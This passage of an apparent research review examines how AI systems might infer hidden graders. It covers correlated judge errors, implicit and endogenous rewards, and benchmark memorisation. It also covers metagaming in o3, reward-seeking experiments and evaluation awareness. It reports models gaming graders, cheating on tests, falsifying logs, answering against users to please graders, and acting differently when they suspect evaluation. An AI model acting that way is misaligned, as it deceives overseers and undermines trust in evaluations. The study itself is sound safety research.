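effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Hard items can make judges look dependent, because everyone tends to get them wrong. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty explains only a small part of it.

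Model family made surprisingly little difference. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, or 0.109 higher on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

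*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern among newer models. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across the six frontier models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between models in the Gemini family.

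To see how much correlated errors help with simulation, suppose that a system and a hidden judge each err on 8% of pairs, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the system is wrong about a pair, the chance that the judge is also wrong about it is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The system would match the judge on about 93.5% of pairs, slightly more than the 92% it would match if it always knew which answer was better.

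The evidence that models are better at simulating judges from their own family is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that, among smaller open models, those from the same family shared more errors than those from different families on one dataset (by 0.19) but fewer on RewardBench (by 0.078). Errors were more similar between near-copies: two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random seed, had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. The safest reading is that an exact copy of the judge simulates it best, a near-copy simulates it well, and otherwise being from the same family helps little.

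Capability seems to matter more than model family. The errors of the frontier models and the smaller open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. A designer who replaces a judge from the system's own family with a rival company's best model may therefore gain very little secrecy, while a weaker judge would be harder for a frontier system to imitate by introspection. But the smaller open models chose the better answer only about 66% of the time, and anyone who knew which one the designer picked could download and run it.

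Using a different kind of judge may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of grading model. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. The study's results could not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unwritten rubric conventions.

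Simulating human judges is different from simulating model judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people labelling the same sentence pairs provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. People also judge verbosity differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between an answer's verbosity rating and its raw length was 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for human raters.

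A model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had people and GPT-4 choose between summaries of forum posts. In one comparison, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% or 70% of the time, depending on the prompt. With the simpler prompt, however, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A system that used this simulated judge to search for summaries would tend to find ones that people consider too long.

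### The reward that training leaves behind

That paper's main result is about recovering a scorer from a trained model, and the summaries were only a test case for it. To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a number. They then adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version, called the reference model.

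For a prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, r is the reward, π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference.

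The solution takes a few steps. Define a new set of probabilities by scaling up each answer's reference probability according to its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

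Substituting this into the training objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible result of training. By the last equation, the reward is β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

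Suppose that the prompt asks for a sorting function and only two answers are possible. Answer A has explanatory comments and answer B has none. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. After training, each has probability 0.5. With β set to 1 and natural logarithms:

| Answer | Reference | Trained | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with comments | 0.2 | 0.5 | log 2.5 = 0.92 |
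| B, without comments | 0.8 | 0.5 | log 0.625 = −0.47 |

The reward for A was therefore 1.39 higher than the reward for B, so the scorer rewarded comments. The trained model gives both answers equally often, so this preference shows up only in how its probabilities differ from the reference model's. Inferring the reward this way therefore requires both models' probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, converts the difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers A. Here that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)), or 80%. The prompt-only term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the probability can be calculated without it.

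That term still limits what anyone can recover. Rewards of 0.92 and −0.47 would produce the same trained model as rewards of 10.92 and 9.53. The log ratio can rank answers to one prompt, which is all that best-of-n selection needs, but it can't compare answers to different prompts or show whether an answer clears a pass mark.

The identity also assumes that training reached the best solution to this objective. Real training stops earlier, and developers often combine several rewards or train in several stages. The log ratio then gives the reward for which the finished model would have been optimal, which may differ from any scorer the developers used. Not knowing β is less serious, since β scales the differences between rewards without changing their order.

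Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to simplify training, not to expose hidden scorers. Because a language model and its reference already define a reward, developers can fit that reward directly to people's choices and skip the separate reward model. A developer who has both models can also use the reward to score new answers. An agent that only reads and writes text normally can't, because it sees neither model's probabilities.

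*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes another way to estimate the reward, using the outputs of a model trained with RLHF. The method adds a small scoring layer to a base language model and adjusts the layer until its rewards fit those outputs. It doesn't need the trained model's probabilities, but the result is an approximation that depends on which features of the text the base model represents.

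All these methods recover the scorer that developers used in training. They help simulate a hidden judge only if its preferences resemble that scorer's.

### Recognising a valid route without finding one

Researchers call the log ratio an implicit reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be good at judging answers the model can't produce, even though raising an answer's reward means raising its probability.

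The researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link, but finding a valid route can be extremely hard in a large network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of proposed routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, which adds a separate scoring layer to the same language model. The model with the implicit reward could not generate any valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

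The identity explains how this can happen, because it makes the implicit reward depend on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. If training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, the ratio is 100 and the reward is high, but the model will still almost never produce the route. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ without the total probability of right answers growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

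This matters for withheld scorers because a trained model may contain a usable test for answers it can't write. But the same paper shows that such a test can be fragile. The researchers trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, using four hand-written ways of saying each. The implicit rewards were right every time with the original wordings but only about 2% of the time with paraphrases. Explicit reward models were still right every time with the paraphrases.

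Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit rewards ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. Training raises the probability of particular words, which makes other words that could have appeared in the same place less likely. If the model learns to say "I agree", another way of agreeing can lose probability and therefore reward. An explicit reward model avoids this by scoring the hidden representation, which is the set of internal numbers a language model computes from the text. Sentences that mean the same thing tend to have similar hidden representations.

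The failure was less extreme with realistic data. In general chat experiments on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers. On mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, implicit rewards did as well or better. Changes of wording therefore seem to hurt implicit rewards more than changes of subject do. This is still a serious problem for a system that searches for high-scoring answers, because many of its candidates will be different wordings of the same answer.

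Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that learned rewards in general face a version of this problem. Every small change to an answer produces text that probably wasn't in the reward model's training data, and as training changes what a system writes, the reward model must score text increasingly unlike that data.

A trained model's hidden representation may also contain its own reward signal. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to read a model's hidden representation and predict whether its answer would be correct. The network needed less than 1% of the numbers in the representation, even before the model had begun to answer. Setting 1% of the numbers in a single layer to zero cut one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to between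 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same proportion at random made little difference.

The signal is about whether an answer is right, so it would help more in simulating a judge that has the answer key than one with unusual tastes. To find it, the researchers needed access to the model's internals and answers they had already graded. Their experiments don't establish that the scorer used in training created the signal.

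### Rewards from ordinary text prediction

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Nobody grades its answers at this stage. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that the resulting model nonetheless contains a usable reward, which they call the endogenous reward.

Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. They show that one form of this problem has the same mathematical objective as next-token training, since both try to make the recorded text as probable as possible. The scores that a trained model computes for each possible next token therefore already solve it. For a complete answer, the reward comes out as

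reward = α log π(answer | prompt) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where α is a constant that plays the same role as β. For answers of equal length, this is the earlier identity with a reference model that considers every token equally likely. It therefore needs the probabilities of only one model.

Asking a model to grade an answer is a special case of endogenous reward. If the prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the words "Is the answer correct?", the probability that the model continues with "Yes" gives an endogenous reward for that one-word reply. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the endogenous reward outperformed prompted model judges and could beat reward models trained on human preferences.

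The theory assumes that the training text came from a near-optimal expert, someone whose writing already earns close to the highest possible reward while varying as much as that allows. It then limits how far the preferences implied by the endogenous reward can be from the true ones. The distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

α × H × ε / 2

where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest difference between the log probabilities that the model and the expert give to any token. With α at 1, an answer of 1,000 tokens and an ε of only 0.01, the limit is 5. As the distance can never exceed 1 anyway, the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. The endogenous reward may still work well for long answers, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

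Text from the internet is also a poor match for the expert. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to repeat it in half of its answers. An endogenous reward built from such text would give the false statement about as much credit as the true one, because it rewards whatever is common. Li and colleagues also accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour would not identify the true reward, since many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

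Training on high-quality examples makes the assumption more plausible, but the model still favours commonplace text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) studies open-ended writing and describes a "triviality bias" that appears when a model's own confidence serves as its reward. At each step, the token with the highest reward is the one the model already considers most likely, so optimising for this reward pushes the model towards predictable text. The paper's correction compares a specialist model, trained on good examples from one field, with a generalist, so it again needs a second model.

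## Inferring the grading criteria from the task and from training

An agent that can't see a model's probabilities or internal numbers can still infer the grading criteria from the wording of the task, the conventions of the field, what it remembers of the benchmark, and habits learned from earlier grading. Its developers may also have put some of the criteria in its prompt. Forming a belief about the criteria, being right about them, and acting on the belief are separate, and most of the evidence concerns only one of the three.

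### What a request leaves unsaid

The request for a sorting function didn't specify whether to reorder the caller's list or return a new one. A Python programmer would look for a clue in the function's name. Python's built-in "sorted" returns a new list, while "sort" changes the existing one, so the tests for a function called "sorted_scores" probably check for a new list. This is a good guess because the person who wrote the tests knows the same convention.

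In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how well agents meet requirements that users expect but never state. They built 205 scenarios around the actions available on an iPhone. One language model simulated the phone, and another checked the agent's work against a hidden rubric, typically with three to five criteria. The agents could not ask the user questions.

In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The rubric requires the agent to connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio so that both people hear the whole recording, and balance left and right evenly. The request doesn't mention mono audio or balance, but an agent can see from the settings that mono audio is off and the balance is far to the right. In one recorded attempt, an agent read the settings, corrected both, and restarted the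 podcast, which pauses when mono audio comes on.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria, so many of its failures were partial. These figures understate how well agents handle ordinary requests, because the researchers revised scenarios until a model failed and kept only those that at least one frontier model failed and at least one passed completely. Newer models have since replaced the ones that did best, though newer models didn't always score higher in the study. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while the later GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%.

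Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then examined 156 partly successful attempts, focusing on those where the agent could have found the missing information. Agents often acted before checking for problems such as calendar conflicts. Others turned on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. An agent that inspects its surroundings more thoroughly would recover more of the rubric even if it were no better at guessing.

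An agent that does well on these scenarios has inferred much of a hidden rubric, and no designer would want to prevent this. Two experts reviewed each scenario to check that its requirements reflected shared expectations, so an agent that infers the rubric has understood the user. Inference becomes a problem when the scorer rewards something the user doesn't want.

### Remembering a public benchmark

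A model can also satisfy hidden criteria by remembering an answer that satisfied them before. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes a November 2026 test of whether AI-written code works and is secure. The company removed 63 solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the software maintainers' own fixes from its training. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, so it has a commercial interest in how such models perform.

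A model that remembers a task's original fix from training doesn't need to reconstruct the scorer. Remembering the fix helps most when the hidden tests require something the task description doesn't mention. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real changes to open-source projects. Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix passes tests that may reject a correct program written from the description.

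Withholding the test files doesn't help when the fix is already in a public project's history. Using newly written tasks helps until those tasks end up in training data.

### Criteria that a tuned prompt carries

Developers who tune a prompt against a scorer before release, as in Chen's procedure, can also pass the grading criteria to the system through that prompt. How much of the criteria the prompt contains depends on what information the tuning method receives. A method that receives only scores keeps the wording that scored well, and may do so without identifying why it worked, while a method that also receives written feedback can turn that feedback into instructions.

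In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads records of earlier attempts, with written feedback on what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. One of the published prompts is for the second search in a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents more than once. The original prompt did little more than name the inputs and the output. The tuned version instructs the model to look for documents that the first search missed, and to avoid merely rephrasing the question. During tuning, the feedback had identified the relevant documents that the system still had to find, so the tuned prompt is a general version of that feedback. It doesn't describe how the scorer calculates a mark.

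Those instructions would help under any sensible scorer. But a tuning method could also add instructions that suit one scorer's quirks. If a judge marked down every answer without headings, a method that used its comments would soon add an instruction to use headings. The released system would then satisfy the judge without having inferred anything about it, and withholding the judge after tuning would not prevent this.

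### How o3 came to reason about its graders

Training can also instil criteria. If graders reward a habit often enough, the model may keep it without having any belief about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to add a marker that makes the test software skip difficult tests. A fixed habit like this stops working when the scorer changes, for instance if it ignores the marker, but a model that reasons about its grader can adapt.

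In their OpenAI post on metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how such reasoning develops. They took the term from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. A language model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. But if the scenario in its prompt explicitly provides all the available information about grading, reasoning about that information doesn't count as metagaming.

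Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. At several points they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model voiced awareness of being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The researchers also used another model to search the chains of thought for metagaming in the broader sense, which increased on both kinds of test.

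Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain why the model mentioned graders more often. In one alignment test, an agent records values that exceed a permitted limit and faces pressure to falsify the log. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily on this test, while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model's behavior also changed, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

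### Wrong guesses about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that a model can recognise a test and still get the criteria wrong. Suppose a test checks whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The model may correctly conclude that this is an alignment test but believe that it rewards following every instruction. It would then follow the dangerous instructions in order to pass, and fail as a result.

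The transcripts contain many guesses about how answers would be graded. In one transcript from the log test, the model speculated that a language model might rate how believable its answer was, that software might classify the text, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords. Each of these scorers could reward a different answer. In another test, the model's ideas about what earned reward became more varied as training continued, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

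The model's references to its grader were also imprecise. Across five alignment tests, it used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seemed to use its name for almost anything connected with deception, alignment or evaluation. A high rate of metagaming is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconstructed the criteria accurately.

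### Metagaming after safety training and in real use

Safety training changed the rate of metagaming by very different amounts on different tests.

| Alignment test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

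Misaligned actions also increased on the quiz, from 1.7% of samples to 10.8%, but fell on the log test from 95.2% to 0.7%. The fall could mean that the model had learned to behave honestly for good reasons, or that it still reasoned about graders but no longer wrote that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They point out that a model can get through safety training by slightly adjusting its guess about what earns reward, which may be easier than learning to care about the user or about OpenAI's published rules for its models.

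Metagaming is rare in real use. Besides the 0.03% of ChatGPT turns mentioned earlier, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent. The model did not show awareness that it was in actual use in any of the confirmed cases. These figures cover only what the models wrote down, but they suggest that ordinary requests seldom prompt explicit reasoning about a grader. The much higher rates on tests matter more for withheld scorers, because designers most often withhold scorers during tests.

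### A more innocent reading of the transcripts

The concept of metagaming depends on where a scenario ends, which only the prompt's author knows. One author may want the model to think only about the code, while another may send nearly the same request and expect the model to consider how someone will test the code, as a careful programmer would. A model that tries to work out which author wrote the prompt is already reasoning about something outside the scenario, so it is metagaming whatever the answer is.

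Some of the prompts were also strange enough to make an attentive reader wonder where they came from. One asked the model whether a question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model gave the wrong answer. Its chain of thought was long and confused, which is understandable because the phrase has no clear meaning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree in part, writing that metagaming does no harm in itself and that the model's reasoning didn't resemble the openly malicious personas seen in some other experiments. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stretch of training. They also found that reading the chain of thought didn't reveal why the model took misaligned actions, and that metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

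In the quiz, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned about the evaluation more and more as training went on. This increase did not appear in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Both versions mentioned the evaluation, so attention to the prompt alone should have produced similar results. The model seems to have thought more about the evaluation when it had a reason to do badly. In a transcript from another test, it looked for whichever answers would count as correct and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

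So the innocent reading is a good reason not to treat every mention of a hidden test as a sign of bad motives. It doesn't refute the claim that models form beliefs about their graders, or that training makes them do this more.

Transcripts can also miss such beliefs. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. Anthropic has looked for unwritten signs of these beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. To find out whether such beliefs affect behaviour, researchers need to change what a model believes and see whether it acts differently.

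### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a version of o3 from late in its capability training was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained data, apparently included by accident, showing that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model ignored the request and answered 4.

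Reward-seeking and metagaming can occur separately. A model might reason about its grader and still do what the user wants, or it might pursue a reward that the prompt openly describes without speculating about anything outside the scenario. The definition doesn't specify whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification.

Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe the prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which meant training the models further on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks written as though a particular claim about graders were true.

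Suppose the documents imply that graders reward Python code that builds a list with a comprehension, in one compact expression, rather than step by step with a for-loop. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may have made it use comprehensions more just by mentioning them.

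To separate these explanations, Contrastive SDF sets the grader against another authority and trains two copies of the same model. The documents for the first copy imply that the grader prefers comprehensions and that the user prefers loops. The documents for the second copy reverse both preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions rather than loops:

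grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and the user prefers comprehensions)

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that used them 70% of the time regardless would have a gap of zero, so an existing tendency to use comprehensions cancels out. The effect of mentioning comprehensions also cancels out, since both sets of documents discuss them. A model that always sided with the user would have a gap of −100 percentage points.

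The other authority can also be OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation, which serves as a control. The researchers can leave out the grader and set two of the other authorities against each other to test whether training has made the model more responsive to authority in general.

On three features of coding style, later versions of o3 tended to favour the grader over another authority by a wider margin than earlier versions did. When neither authority was a grader, the gaps stayed small and changed less between versions. Capability training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

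The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that graders reward completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs for its task. The grader's supposed preferences affected whether the model kept that promise much more in a late version of o3 than in an early one. The same thing happened on the log test. This is stronger evidence than the transcripts because the researchers changed the model's belief and saw its behaviour change as a result.

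### Checking the measurement on known reward hackers

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two open models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking version. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had picked up reward hacking less strongly.

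Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking, as the model that habitually skipped tests shows, so the researchers also ran a more direct check. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please.

The original gpt-oss-120b's gap of 33 points is harder to interpret. An ordinary model may already be somewhat reward-seeking, or the documents about graders may have influenced coding more than the documents about the other authorities did. Comparing versions of one model is safer than drawing conclusions from the size of a single gap.

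The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the released model. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, the experiment supports the claim that models act on such beliefs, but it doesn't show that a model facing a withheld scorer would form correct beliefs unaided. If the task and training contain no evidence about a criterion, even a strongly reward-seeking model can only guess.

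### Telling Fable 5.2 that the environment measures behaviour

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a much smaller study, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) changed a model's beliefs through its prompt. The test used a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

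Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line doesn't mention cheating, so Fable 5.2 seems to have inferred that the benchmark would penalize the shortcut and acted on that inference.

The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and, because such tests are expensive, used only the prompt change that had looked most informative in earlier experiments. The line is also a blunt hint of a kind a model would not normally see. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but the author became less sure of this and changed the title. A model may also distrust a claim in its prompt or read it as a hint about how to behave, which is why Højmark and colleagues used training instead.

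Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves better when a trap is easy to recognise. It cheated about 10% of the time in environments that peralice's group was developing to catch cheating, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary coding benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured, and tailored its code to the evaluation data.

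In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator model examined the internal activity behind each transcript and a judge model scored the findings. The judge flagged 43% of the transcripts as cases where the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the effect's size or direction. If awareness of the test mostly led the model to behave better, the audit makes it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

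## The gap between producing answers and checking them

A system that has correctly inferred a scorer's criteria still has to work out which of its answers meet them. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. But someone who knows that an answer must state the true median of 45,000 records can't check a proposed median without doing most of the calculation. The difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it, called the generator-verifier gap, largely determines how useful a reconstructed scorer is.

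### Measuring the gap by filtering answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this loose idea a formal definition. A model f answers a question many times. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and the scores determine how much each answer counts. In the simplest version, answers that score below a threshold count for nothing. The gap is the expected quality of the answers after this reweighting, minus their expected quality before it:

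gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

Here J is expected quality, û_g is the verifier's score and w turns that score into a weight. When f and g are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by checking its own answers.

Suppose a model writes a correct sorting function 40% of the time, and its own check accepts 80% of the correct functions and 30% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 functions, the check accepts 32 correct and 18 faulty ones. Accuracy is 64% among the accepted functions, compared with 40% overall, so the gap is 24 percentage points. A check that accepted correct and faulty functions equally often would have a gap of zero, however strict it was.

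A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question. In the sorting example, the relative gap is 24 points out of a possible 60, or 40%.

### How the gap varied in 2024

The experiments used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models explained their reasoning, rated each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those rated 8 or higher.

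| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap mostly rose with model size, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The trend depended on how the models checked answers. When they gave only a one-word verdict, filtering made some medium-sized models' answers worse. Versions trained as assistants didn't always show the trend either.

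When one model checked another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because the stronger generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

The type of task also made a large difference. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, although checking a solution is simple. On trivia questions, the larger model was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than half a point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little.

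These figures are out of date, because a current frontier model would solve nearly all of the GSM8K problems and small sudokus on the first attempt, leaving almost no gap to measure. The finding that the gap depends on the task and the method of checking is more likely to still hold than any of the numbers.

### Combining many weak verifiers

A model may gain a lot from having other models check its answers, even if it gains nothing from checking them itself. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, then compared ways of picking one answer per question.

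| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

(They define the gap as the difference between a perfect verifier and the one in use, so in their paper a large gap means that the verifier is poor.)

On every benchmark, having the model verify its own answers scored within a point of taking its first answer. Weaver, the paper's own method, achieved about four-fifths of the gain that a perfect verifier would have provided. It converts the scores of 33 open judges and reward models into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful judges and models, and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

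Weaver estimates how reliable each voter is without an answer key, using how often each pair of voters agrees. If their errors are independent, two accurate voters will agree more often than two poor ones. Each pair's rate of agreement gives an equation involving both voters' accuracies, and Weaver solves for the accuracies that best fit all the equations. It also needs a rough estimate of how often the answers are right, which it gets from labelled answers to about 1% of the questions.

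The assumption of independence is doubtful, since Kohli and others found that models often make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each additional verifier to shared biases. But they measured Weaver's accuracy against the true answers, so the gain is real even if the assumption is wrong. They also trained a verifier with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. A developer with only a handful of labelled questions could therefore build a fairly good substitute for an answer key that takes little compute to run.

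### Training a model to check

Getting better at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen models on mathematics. They rewarded one copy for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. All the copies then judged solutions written by a different model.

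| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little or nothing to improve their checking. For the largest model, it improved checking nearly as much as training to check did, so the separation between the two skills may fade as models grow. Training to check also improved solving. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check solved 38.4% of the problems, and the copy trained to solve them solved 38.9%. The solutions from the model trained to check were about a quarter as long.

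Both kinds of training relied on reference answers, much as Arbiter's relied on official verdicts.

### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

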